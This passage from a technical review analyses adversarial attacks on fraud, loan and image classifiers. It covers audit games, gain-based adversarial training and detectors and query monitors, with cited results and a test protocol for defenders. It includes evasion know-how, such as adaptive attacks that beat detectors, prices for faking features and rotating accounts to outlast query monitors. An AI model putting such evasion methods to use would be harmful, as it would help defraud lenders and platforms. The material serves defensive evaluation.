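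| Way to qualify | Cost without audits | Cost at p = 0.05 | Cost at p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes his assets when the probability of an audit is 5% and earns the credential when it is 40%. Lower rates of 20% for assets and 15% for income are enough to make honesty at least as good for him as faking, but the lender has to audit both. If it audits assets at 40% and income at only 5%, he fakes his income instead.

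This makes a limited number of audits hard to allocate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that if applicants have different but overlapping ways to cheat, finding the allocation that deters the most cheating under a fixed limit is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case efficiently. There is an efficient method if the lender can buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price.

Audits sometimes flag honest applicants. Once the audit rate is high enough to deter cheating, raising it further only produces more of these mistakes, so more audits can be worse even when they are affordable. In a simple version of the model with one type of cheater, the best rate is the lowest one that deters him.

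An example in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how sharply behaviour can change when the audit rate crosses a threshold. Half of the people qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Someone in the first group can claim 2, but pays a penalty of 4 if an audit catches him, which happens with probability p. Lying is worth 2 − 4p and honesty is worth 1, so he lies if p is below 25% and tells the truth if it is above. At exactly 25% he is indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume the worst case, that everyone in his position lies.

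At an audit rate of 25%, the organisation making the payments therefore gets a payoff of only 0.25 per person, but just above 25% it gets nearly 1.875. No rate is optimal, because the organisation can always do slightly better by moving closer to 25% from above. In practice, it should leave a margin above 25%, since a rate of 30% still gives it 1.85, while 20% gives it 0.20.

Heavier penalties can reduce the number of audits needed. Doubling the penalty to 8 would halve the required audit rate to 12.5%. Das and colleagues prove that a heavier penalty never reduces the best result the organisation can guarantee, nor the best guaranteed total for the organisation and the applicants together. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a different conclusion about the total. In their model, a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the largest penalty it can impose and very few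 audits, while someone who also counts that harm prefers a smaller penalty and more audits. The results differ because audits in Das and colleagues' model never accuse an honest person. A bank that freezes accounts by mistake is closer to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model.

Both papers assume that people know the audit rate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that hiding it wouldn't generally deter more cheating for the same number of audits, but they assume that people never overestimate a hidden rate. The surveys of ordinary crime make that assumption doubtful.

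### When an equilibrium is a poor guide

Most of these games assume that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the bank reviews on 10% of days because it believes the fraudster has $1,000 to lose, but he would lose only a $20 card. The bank would have to review on about 55% of days to make small payments as attractive to him as large ones. At 10%, he always sends $200, and the bank loses an average of $185 instead of $110.

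The bank can avoid this error without learning anything about the fraudster. If it reviews on 60% of days, it loses an average of $110 whichever payment he sends. This equals its average loss at the equilibrium, but it no longer depends on his payoffs or on whether he is rational. Dritsoula and colleagues recommend their equilibrium strategy partly because it protects the defender in this way, but equilibrium strategies in other games may not, and the 10% review rate is one that doesn't.

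A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs could also forecast his behaviour from a range of possible payoffs, or learn from experience. Das and colleagues give a learning method for a population whose make-up is unknown and may change from round to round. Its average shortfall against the best fixed audit policy in hindsight falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. To use the method, the organisation must still know what a false claim is worth and what the penalty costs.

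Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real attackers and defenders would reach a mixed equilibrium, or stay there if they did, even with known payoffs. In the bank example, the fraudster's best choice is always a large payment at a review rate of 9% and always a small one at 11%. The bank can leave a margin above the rate at which the fraudster switches, as in the audit example. If the fraudster knows the rate, the bank loses an average of $85.50 at 11% and $186.50 at 9%.

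Real fraudsters probably wouldn't respond so precisely. To distinguish a 9% rate from an 11% one with reasonable confidence, a fraudster would need to make about 1,300 large payments and would lose $1,000 on around 130 of them. Most fraudsters would give up or change their methods long before then.

When attackers learn slowly, a new detector can also look better than it is. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a defender who begins to check how many of a user's network connections fail, in addition to how often the user accesses a valuable server. The defender's payoff rose while attackers didn't know about the second check, then fell once they adapted to it. It stayed higher than with one check, but by much less than at first. A trial that ends before attackers adapt would measure only the initial gain.

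A single equilibrium can't describe several kinds of attacker at once. Suppose some fraudsters use their own accounts and would lose $1,000 if caught, while others use stolen cards and would lose $20. If the bank announces a review rate slightly above 10%, the account holders send $80 and the card thieves send $200. A rate slightly above 55% makes both groups send $80, but the extra reviews raise the bank's average loss from account holders from $85 to about $107. The higher rate lowers the bank's overall average loss only if card thieves make up more than about 22% of fraudsters.

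Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find the same pattern in a population with a continuous range of possible losses. If audits are costly and the lender has to use one audit rate for everyone, the best rate often deters only the people with the most to lose and leaves some cheating among the rest.

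## Testing defences trained against small or cheap changes

Besides reviewing more payments, a bank can retrain its classifier so that cheap disguises stop working. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. The defender has to choose which attacker to simulate, and Kireev and colleagues tested what happens when that choice is wrong.

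### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to reduce its average loss ℓ on past examples. Adversarial training adds a simulated attacker. For each example, the attacker looks for the change within his budget that increases the loss most. The model then adjusts its weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples, and the attacker tries again:

minimise over θ the average of [max over x' of ℓ(f(x'), y)], subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

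Kireev and colleagues replace the distance limit with a spending limit, c(x, x') ≤ ε. They then use the gain-based limit described earlier, g − τ, which varies by example. With τ = $50, the simulated attacker can spend up to $150 disguising a $200 payment and up to $1,950 disguising a $2,000 one. The attacker ignores a $40 payment, so the model receives it unaltered.

A realistic search for one attack can take seconds and thousands of calls to the model, which is too slow to repeat for every example throughout training. Training therefore simulates the attacker with a faster search that allows partial changes, such as a device that is 60% Android phone and 40% iPhone. The search prices any change of category at the cost of the cheapest change available. It can reach every input that a real attacker could afford, as well as many that nobody could send.

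The model may lose some accuracy by defending against impossible attacks. Its robustness is also not guaranteed, because the fast search can miss the most damaging change. Kireev and colleagues therefore tested the trained models with the slower, realistic search.

### Bots, card fraud and home loans

They used three public datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Examples | What the attacker can change | Gain |
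|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Tell bots from people | 3,400 accounts | Likes, retweets, tweets and replies | Number of followers |
| IEEECIS | Detect card fraud | 600,000 transactions | Device type, email domain, card type | Transaction amount |
| HomeCredit | Predict loan defaults | 300,000 applications | 28 of the 33 features used | Loan amount |

The prices came from darknet markets where possible and were otherwise rough guesses. A new email domain costs 20 cents. On a loan application, changing the hour of submission costs 10 cents, each extra dollar of declared income costs a dollar, temporarily transferring a car to someone else costs $100, and a fake university diploma costs $1,000.

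The most elaborate price is for raising an external credit score, which some people do by paying to share the account of a person with excellent credit. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such arrangement costs $10,000 and halves the distance to a perfect score of 1, so $10,000 raises a score of 0.5 to 0.75 and $20,000 raises it to 0.875.

They attacked three types of model: logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees (which add up the results of many small trees) and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data. They also set two baselines for judging a defence:

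| Accuracy without attacks | Bots | Card fraud | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Changeable features blanked out | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Random guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Blanking out every feature the attacker can change makes the model immune to these attacks. A trained defence is useful only if it is more accurate than the blanked-out model and more robust than an undefended one. For bot detection, blanking out the features lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so Kireev and colleagues tested no other defence on that task. For home loans, it leaves a model only slightly better than guessing.

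### Attacks on undefended models

The next table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over the three types of model. In the last column, the attacker spends no more than the example is worth to him.

| | Lower fixed budget | Higher fixed budget | Budget equal to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 45% ($10) | 57% ($30) | 56% |
| Bots | 80% ($1,000) | 85% ($10,000) | 22% |

Almost every successful disguise for a card payment was worth what it cost. For bots, roughly three quarters of the successful disguises cost more than the account was worth if each follower is valued at a dollar. Reporting only the 85% success rate would greatly overstate how many attacks are worth making.

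For card fraud, close to 100% of attacks against TabNet could succeed, with an average profit of about $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate to begin with. For home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, because the calculation counts the whole loan as the attacker's gain.

These profits may be slightly too low, because the search didn't always find the cheapest disguise. On average, its disguises cost 1.8 times the minimum. The median was equal to the minimum, but a few disguises cost more than 100 times as much.

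### When the defender assumes the wrong attacker

Kireev and colleagues then trained TabNet models against each kind of attacker and tested them against both:

| Model trained against | Real attacker | Card fraud | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Fixed budget | Effective up to the assumed budget | Effective up to the assumed budget |
| Gain-based budget | Gain-based budget | Effective if he wants at least the assumed profit | Effective, but some attacks still succeed |
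| Gain-based budget | Fixed budget | Better than no defence | Much better than no defence |
| Fixed budget | Gain-based budget | Helps, but a large budget costs too much accuracy | Little help, and sometimes higher profits |

Gain-based training helped against both attackers. On home loans, even a model trained with τ = $1 million, which ignores every loan below that amount, reduced the attack success rate by 40% without losing accuracy. Against attackers with a fixed budget, fixed-budget training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness when budgets were small, and gain-based training did when they were large.

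Fixed-budget training failed most clearly on home loans against an attacker guided by the gain. It barely improved on the undefended model, and with ε = $4,000 the attacker's average profit rose.

That rise may look worse than it is, because the average covers only successful attacks. Suppose attacks on 100 small loans would each bring a profit of $100,000 and attacks on 100 large ones $700,000, and every attack succeeds. The average profit is $400,000 and the total is $80 million. A defence that stops only the attacks on small loans raises the average to $700,000 but lowers the total to $70 million. Kireev and colleagues' average would also rise if a defence made attackers richer, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Multiplying it by the success rate gives the profit per attempted attack, which in this example falls from $400,000 to $350,000.

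The paper's list of training settings omits both the $4,000 budget and the $1 million margin, which makes the two results harder to reproduce. The broader finding doesn't depend on those two settings, because fixed-budget training also helped little with home loans at other settings.

### Why one budget protects the wrong examples

A model trained against a fixed attack budget of $10,000 gives up accuracy on a $5,000 loan to defend against attacks that would lose the attacker money. It also leaves a $1 million loan exposed to anyone willing to spend $50,000.

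At the assumed prices, $4,000 is enough to raise a credit score from 0.5 to about 0.62. An applicant for a $1 million loan who wants a profit of $800,000 can still spend $200,000, enough to make the score almost perfect. A model trained only on the smaller change has not been trained to resist the larger one.

The same problem should be much milder for card fraud. Changing all three features costs only $20.30, so a $30 budget covers every possible change, as does the gain from any payment above $20.30. The two kinds of training differ only for small payments or for attackers who demand a large profit. This also explains why training with ε = $30 reduced accuracy so much, because the model had to resist every change to the three features and so could learn little from them.

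A wider search supports this explanation. When Kireev and colleagues kept 100 candidates at each step instead of one, the success rate was 56.53% both with a $30 limit and with no limit. However, the prices can't explain why their standard search reached 68% with no limit.

Perturbation budgets can also vary for reasons unrelated to the attacker's gain. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) argues against giving every image the same budget, and sets each one according to how easily the model misclassifies the image. This might help accuracy, but a fraudster still gains only $5 from a $5 payment that the model easily misclassifies.

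### If the attacker fears detection

None of these experiments includes a detection probability p or a loss on detection L. In one case, though, the results carry over directly. If the attacker keeps the gain when detected, and p is the same for every version, he attacks when

g − c ≥ τ + pL

This is the same rule that a risk-free attacker would follow if he required pL more profit. A fraudster with p = 0.05, L = $1,000 and τ = 0 accepts the same disguises as a risk-free attacker with τ = $50, a value Kireev and colleagues tested, but his average profit is $50 lower than the risk-free attacker's.

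If detection forfeits the gain, the extra margin grows with the payment, so no single τ fits every payment. The training method can still use the risk-adjusted budget derived earlier, g − p(g + L) − τ, or zero where that is negative. With τ = 0, the budgets to defend against are:

| Payment | No risk | p = 0.05, L = $20 | p = 0.05, L = $1,000 | p = 0.20, L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $46.50 | $0 | $0 |
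| $200 | $200 | $189 | $140 | $0 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,899 | $1,850 | $1,400 |

A smaller budget should let the model keep more of its accuracy because it has fewer disguises to resist, but only if the budget falls below the price of a disguise. With p = 0.05 and L = $1,000, the fraudster can still afford all three changes, at $20.30, for any payment above about $74, so the bank could relax its defence only for smaller payments.

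If the bank overestimates how much the attacker fears detection, it may leave valuable payments unprotected. Suppose it trains its model for p = 0.20 and L = $1,000, but the fraudster believes p is 0.05 and risks only a $20 card. The simulated attacker never disguises a $200 payment, but the real one would spend up to $189 to disguise it.

Errors in p matter more for larger gains. On a $1 million loan, the same error makes the lender defend against a budget about $150,000 smaller than the attacker's. At the prices above, that would buy him $150,000 of extra declared income. An error in L changes every budget by the same amount, so it matters most for small payments.

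If p differs between versions, the simulated attacker has to subtract the expected loss for each x' as he searches, which requires an estimate of p for every version. Training against the full gain avoids the need for these estimates, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### Confirmation with more realistic prices

A follow-up paper, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), gave the simulated attacker more realistic prices. A new Hotmail address costs 12 cents, but an EarthLink address costs $50 because it requires an internet subscription, and some old domains accept no new users. The earlier training method would have given all these changes the lowest price. With separate prices, the model can keep using an expensive domain as evidence that a payment is genuine. The new method did better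 in every test, with and without attacks.

They also transferred the protection to decision trees, which many fraud systems use. They first train part of a neural network against the attacker, so that it learns to treat some values of a feature as nearly the same. They then merge those values and train ordinary trees on the result. The table shows the accuracy of one simple type of tree model under attack:

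| Dataset | Attacker's budget | Undefended | Trained against a distance limit | Merged values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | $10 | 44.7% | 11.1% | 66.3% |
| Bank account fraud | $1 | 46.8% | 33.5% | 67.7% |
| Simulated card payments | $100 | 70.9% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Training against a distance limit was worse than no defence on all three datasets. This result is the strongest evidence here that defending against small changes may not protect against affordable ones, although it comes from one type of model and one distance-based method.

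The cost-based method didn't always help much either. On the simulated card payments, it raised a stronger tree model's accuracy under attack by 2.6 points but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 3.5, which is worthwhile only if most fraudsters disguise their payments. The follow-up uses only fixed budgets, so it doesn't retest the advantage of gain-based training.

### Larger benchmarks still use distance

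*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is the largest comparison, covering more than 200 models on five tasks. Its attacks must follow rules that link features, such as a web address being at least as long as the hostname it contains. It limits how far the attacker can move an input, but assigns no gains or costs.

Adversarial training often helped a great deal. On a credit-scoring task, it raised one model's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%. But it reduced another model's accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 12.1%, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs from 66.4% to 15.6%. Defenders therefore can't assume that a method that worked for one model will work for another.

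The benchmark also shows that accuracy can fall sharply when an attacker exceeds the expected limit. TabNet, trained to detect phishing addresses, was 91.8% accurate under attack at the benchmark's usual limit of 0.5, but 0% accurate at a limit of 5. Adding artificial examples to the training data kept its accuracy above 40%.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn a new task from labelled examples supplied with each request, without changing their weights. On the credit-scoring task, attacks reduced the accuracy of two such models to 8.5% and 10.2%. Replacing some of the supplied examples with attacked ones raised accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2% in one test. The researchers deliberately gave the real attacker a distance limit of 0.5 and the simulated one a limit of 0.3, which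 makes this a harder test than most.

The kind of attack matters as well as its size. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained loan models against several attacks and tested each model against all of them. The attacker could change only features that an applicant controls. Training against one gradient-based attack also helped against other gradient-based attacks, but gave little protection against random corruption of the data. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection. As with the home-loan results, this suggests that a defence can look good only because its test resembles its training. However, none of these attackers weighs gains against costs.

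### Tests that miss profitable attacks

Some recent tests leave out most of the attacker's cost. Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) apply the approach of Kireev and colleagues to intrusion detection for internet-connected devices in *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*. They measure cost as the number of changed features, regardless of how hard each is to change, and don't model the attacker's gain. Their two best models were 99.3% accurate without attacks and 98.5% accurate under attack, even when the attacker could change every feature.

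That result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a determined attacker. The search tries one change at a time and discards it unless it immediately causes a misclassification, so it never finds two changes that work only together. A larger budget therefore made no difference once the budget allowed a single change. Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge that the results stayed flat because the search was limited. They also tested the models on records that had been used to train them.

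A scoring rule can also hide profitable attacks. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that gives less weight to attacks that move far from the original input. An attack at twice the accepted distance counts for a tenth of its normal weight, and one at three times the distance counts for about a thirtieth. Rejecting impossible inputs, such as a payment sent from two types of device at once, makes sense, but the rule also discounts large changes that are profitable, such as raising a payment from $200 to $2,000.

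Other tools also combine distance with cost or success. *CaFA* (2025) assumes that attackers are usually rational and want money, and suggests that smaller changes can reduce their costs. This may be true on average, but not for the change of device, which costs only ten cents. *TabAttackBench* (2025) rates attacks by how often they succeed and how hard they are to notice, but does not measure whether they are profitable.

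*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* measures the cost of evasion in units based on how long a change takes. The median was two units for each of its four models, and more than 78% of the changes involved three features. Doubling the cost of easy changes, such as editing a page's links, doubled the median, but doubling the cost of changes to the site's age or traffic had no effect because attackers rarely needed them.

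The paper proves that changing the model can't overcome this limit, assuming that a certain share of phishing sites can escape each model with a single cheapest change. Adversarial training might make a model rely less on the features these changes alter, in which case the assumption would fail. None of the four models was trained this way, so the experiment can't show whether that happens.

### When the prices are wrong

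Kireev and colleagues recommend using a lower bound on costs, which is safe if only attackers change their inputs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) point out in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that this choice can fail when honest people change theirs too.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 600, but believes that anyone can cheaply add 50 points and raises the threshold to 650. If adding points is actually expensive, an honest applicant with 620 can't reach 650, and the lender rejects a good customer. Assuming a low cost is still the safe choice for stopping fraud, but it may worsen the lender's overall results.

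Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that, for some data, a classifier that would be perfect under the assumed costs does no better than guessing if the true costs are slightly different. Small errors are most dangerous when changes are cheap. If likes cost 2.5 cents each, $10 buys 400 of them, but at five cents it buys only 200. The same 2.5-cent error in the price of a $1,000 diploma makes no practical difference.

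One earlier paper recommends training for the worst case over a range of plausible costs, and gives methods for doing this with linear classifiers. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) extends the problem to two stages, where a firm's decisions affect how uncertain it is about later costs. Neither paper includes a loss on detection, but a defender could treat the detection probability p and the loss L as uncertain in the same way.

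### A short test protocol

A defender who wants to know whether adversarial training will stop profitable attacks could test it as follows:

1. List every feature an attacker can change, with a low estimate of the price of each change. Record what each example would be worth to him.
2. Train one model normally and another without the changeable features. Reject any defence that is less robust than the first or less accurate than the second.
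3. Train models with several fixed budgets and several gain-based ones. If there is good evidence about p and L, add models with risk-adjusted budgets.
4. Test every model on new examples against every kind of attacker. Include attackers who have more money, accept less profit or fear detection less than the training assumed.
5. Use an attack that can combine changes and obeys the rules of the data. Simonetto (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, proposes one as the minimum test for any new tabular defence, though it would need a cost limit in place of its distance limit. On a small sample, compare its results with the cheapest possible attacks.
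6. Report the share of examples that withstand each level of spending, and the attacker's total profit divided by all the examples he could have attacked. An average over successful attacks alone can rise when the defence improves.
7. Repeat the test with different prices, especially for the cheapest changes, and with p and L at zero. If a model looks safe only when attackers fear detection, its safety depends on those estimates.

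## Testing defences that rely on detection

Unlike adversarial training, detection leaves the classifier unchanged. A detector flags suspected attacks so that the defender can refuse the input, close the account or investigate the sender. If the penalty for being caught is large, even a detector that misses most attacks may deter attackers. Published tests rarely show whether it would, because they measure how often a detector works but not how much an attacker loses when caught.

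### Three kinds of detector

A single-input test scores how suspicious x' looks, and the defender can set its threshold using innocent inputs alone. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *A Few Large Shifts*. To flag 5% of innocent inputs, the defender scores 5,000 of them, sorts the scores and uses the 4,751st as the threshold. When they tried this on 5,000 other images, the test flagged 5.58%. The threshold works only for traffic similar to the inputs used to set it, and they had to reset it when the innocent images changed.

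A query monitor records queries and looks for a series that resembles a search for an adversarial example. It may be unlikely to recognise an attack from the first query but very likely to recognise it before the search ends. An attacker who prepares x' on his own copy of the model never triggers the monitor.

Human review comes later and can use evidence outside the input. It catches an attack only if something raises an alert, somebody looks at the alert and that person recognises the attack, so its p is the product of these three probabilities. If a test flags 30% of attacks, and investigators look at half of the alerts and recognise 80% of the real attacks among them, p is 0.12.

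Investigators may have good reason to ignore some alerts. In *Evaluation of Classifiers*, Cárdenas and Baras (2006) give an example in which alarms go off for 75% of attacks and 50% of innocent events. To minimise the worst-case error rate, an operator should investigate each alarm with probability 0.8 and ignore the rest. This makes p equal to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, which is lower than the detector's true-positive rate of 0.75.

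| Detector | What it examines | What p refers to | Typical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-input test | x' alone | One submission | Refusal |
| Query monitor | A series of queries | A whole search | Closed account |
| Human review | The attempt and its context | An attack that may already have passed | Closed account, lost goods, sometimes prosecution |

Researchers have tested single-input detectors far more than the other two.

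### Single-input tests under attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three attackers: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows its exact parameters, and one who knows only what kind it is and how the defender trained it. All ten detectors failed against an attacker who targeted them. One detector, for example, caught 98.5% of the altered images of handwritten digits from the attacker who didn't know about it, but the attacker who knew its parameters beat it every time, with changes that were on average only 10% larger.

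This second attacker makes an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Detectors had seemed promising because recognising an altered image looks easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that it is not much easier. Suppose a detector either flags or correctly classifies every x' within a distance ε of x. It can then be turned into a classifier that is correct within ε/2:

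1. If the detector accepts x', use its label.
2. If it flags x', search within ε/2 of x' for an input that it accepts, and use that input's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x'. Any point it finds is within ε of x, where every label the detector accepts is correct. The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

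The proof concerns whether an undetected attack exists. It doesn't establish how often a real attacker finds one, or what happens to an attacker who fails to.

Recent detectors do better, though not by enough to stop a determined attacker. Yun and colleagues' detector looks for inconsistencies between the layers of the classifier's network. It separated altered images from ordinary ones almost perfectly when two common attacks ignored it. They then used an adaptive attack and measured robust accuracy, the share of images on which the attacker did not manage to fool the classifier and avoid the detector together:

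| Detector | Changes up to 0.01, 5% false alarms | Changes up to 8/255, 5% false alarms | Changes up to 8/255, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 75.4% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND, an earlier detector | 88.4% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Four older detectors | 0–62.6% | 0% | 1.6–38.0% |

The 80.8% detection rate is less impressive than it looks because it comes with a 50% false-alarm rate. Flagging images at random with the same false-alarm rate would stop half of all attacks. Few systems could turn away half of their innocent users.

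Robust accuracy also differs from p because it counts attacks that failed to fool the classifier, even if the detector missed them. The 33.7% is therefore an upper limit on the share of attacks that the detector caught. A second adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy to between 20.7% and 23.4%.

Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy to about 93% at 5% false alarms. Much of that accuracy probably comes from the classifier, because BEYOND also reached 93% with such a classifier, though at 25% false alarms. Tramèr's check also suggests some caution. The 93% covers only images that the classifier got right before the attack. If it got 90% of all images right, the check would imply a classifier with roughly 84% robust accuracy at 4/255. This isn't impossible, because classifiers have improved since 2021, but stronger attacks, which Yun and colleagues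 list as future work, might lower the measured accuracy.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second model, the verifier, on attacks that try to fool both it and the classifier. The detector flags an input when the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's answer. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 39% to 47% of adaptive attacks on three image datasets, while four standard detectors caught at most 2.4%. Some standard detectors rated altered images less suspicious than almost all unaltered ones.

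The verifier's results depended on the kind of attack. It was trained with a limit on the largest change to any one colour value. Against an attack that instead limited the overall change, it caught 62% on one set of images but less than 3% on the other two. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives a similar example of an older detector that caught 92.3% of one attack and 16.8% of another. A single p for a detector therefore means little unless the defender knows which attacks to expect.

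The problem extends beyond images to detectors of malicious software packages. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best detector tested in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) caught 95% of the original malicious packages but only 24% after the researchers disguised them.

### The detector's score as a price

An adaptive attack usually combines its two aims in one formula. The attacker looks for the x' that solves

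maximise ℓ(f(x'), y) − λD(x'), subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the same loss as in the distance-based model, and D(x') is the detector's score. The weight λ sets how much success the attacker will give up to look less suspicious. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the earlier curve relating risk to distance.)

This makes λ a price of detection, as a comparison with expected utility shows. Let q be the chance that x' fools the classifier. If the attacker keeps his gain when detected, then

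EU = qg − c − pL

If the cost c is fixed, dividing the expected utility by g shows that the attacker should maximise q − (L/g)p, so λ = L/g. With a gain g of $200 and a loss L of $1,000, λ is 5. For an attacker with the same gain who risks only a $20 card, λ is 0.1. If detection forfeits the gain and nearly every attempt fools the classifier, λ is about 1 + L/g, which is 6 for the $1,000 loss.

These values apply only when both terms are probabilities. Researchers normally use a loss and a raw score, whose units have no fixed relation to money, so λ = 1 in a published attack doesn't mean the attacker gives detection and success equal weight. They try several values of λ and report the one that damages the defence most. Yun and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the choice made little difference at a 5% false alarm rate.

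Choosing λ this way amounts to assuming that L is zero, because robust accuracy counts a detected attack as a mere failure. An attacker with something to lose may prefer a different attack. Suppose detection forfeits the gain, and he can choose between these two invented settings:

| | Fools the classifier | p | Succeeds undetected | EU if L = $0 | EU if L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low λ | 100% | 0.20 | 80% | $140 | −$60 |
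| High λ | 70% | 0.05 | 66.5% | $113 | $63 |

The first attack would look stronger in a standard test, but only the second is profitable for an attacker with $1,000 at stake. A defender who saw only the first attack might conclude that her detector deterred this attacker.

Avoiding detection can also reduce what a successful attack is worth. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, studied robots that predict a short stretch of the future before they act. The attacker alters the camera image to corrupt the prediction, and a detector checks whether the prediction looks natural. Corruption is zero when the prediction is unchanged. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a corrupted prediction a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

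| λ | Detector's AUC | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.279 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.064 |

At λ = 8 the attacker avoids the detector but has given up more than three quarters of the corruption. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't evade the detector without making the attack harmless. The row for λ = 2 makes this less certain, since the detector already does worse than guessing while more than half of the corruption remains. The test covered only four simulated tasks, and it measured the change in the prediction, not whether the robot failed.

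The defender benefits even if the attacker loses only part of the gain. If a $200 gain fell in proportion to the corruption, it would be worth $112 at λ = 2 and $46 at λ = 8. With c = $20 and L = $1,000, the break-even detection probability would fall from 0.15 to about 0.08 at λ = 2 and 0.025 at λ = 8, so a detector that the attacker has mostly learned to avoid could still deter him.

### Query monitors

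The first monitor, from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), compares each new query with earlier ones from the same user. *Blacklight* (2020) found that this monitor detected only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack. Blacklight compares short fingerprints of each query with those of earlier queries from all users, so an attacker's earlier queries are still used for comparison after they open a new account.

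Innocent users can also send similar queries. A security camera, for example, may send thousands of nearly identical pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper limit on the detection rate, and this limit falls as the defender allows fewer false alarms. In the paper's tests of two monitors, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more innocent ones.

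*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* adds a second check. After finding a series of similar queries, its monitor tests whether the classifier's scores are correlated over time. In a search they usually are, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Successive camera pictures should show no such pattern. The averages over five attacks were:

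| Monitor | Small images: caught / false positives | Larger images: caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% / 31% | 91% / 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% / 0% | 54% / 0% |
| New monitor | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |

Of the 7,000 innocent queries in the test traffic, 2,000 were camera pictures. This mix makes the test difficult for Blacklight and may be unlike the traffic of most services. The false-positive rates are also difficult to interpret, because the paper defines them in two ways. If 6% is the share of innocent queries that the monitor flagged, it flagged about 420 innocent queries to find 50 attack queries. If 6% is the share of flagged queries that were innocent, it flagged only about three innocent queries.

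Monitors have done less well in adaptive tests. Attackers who knew about the early monitors evaded them, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection* reports several successful attacks on Blacklight. The new monitor withstood an existing adaptive attack, but given the history of single-input detectors, it seems better to wait for attacks designed against it before judging its robustness.

A monitor that detects nearly every search may still cost the attacker very little. The new monitor detected attacks on small images after about 20 queries on average. If the platform then closed the account and the attacker could continue from a new one, a search of 311 queries, like the modified attack on the content filter, would use up 16 accounts, costing about $4 at 26 cents each. Hooda and colleagues cite a defence that forced an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a model, which would cost $17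 at the same price. Matching queries across accounts matters more than detecting the attack on each account slightly sooner, because matching can end the search.

A defender can also test queries in batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare each batch with a store of clean images and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. With false alarms limited to 5% of clean batches, their test detected 82% of batches of ten adaptive attacks and 99.8% of batches of 20. One of the test's two components, used alone on batches of ten, detected 100% of batches from an ordinary attack but 19% from an adaptive one.

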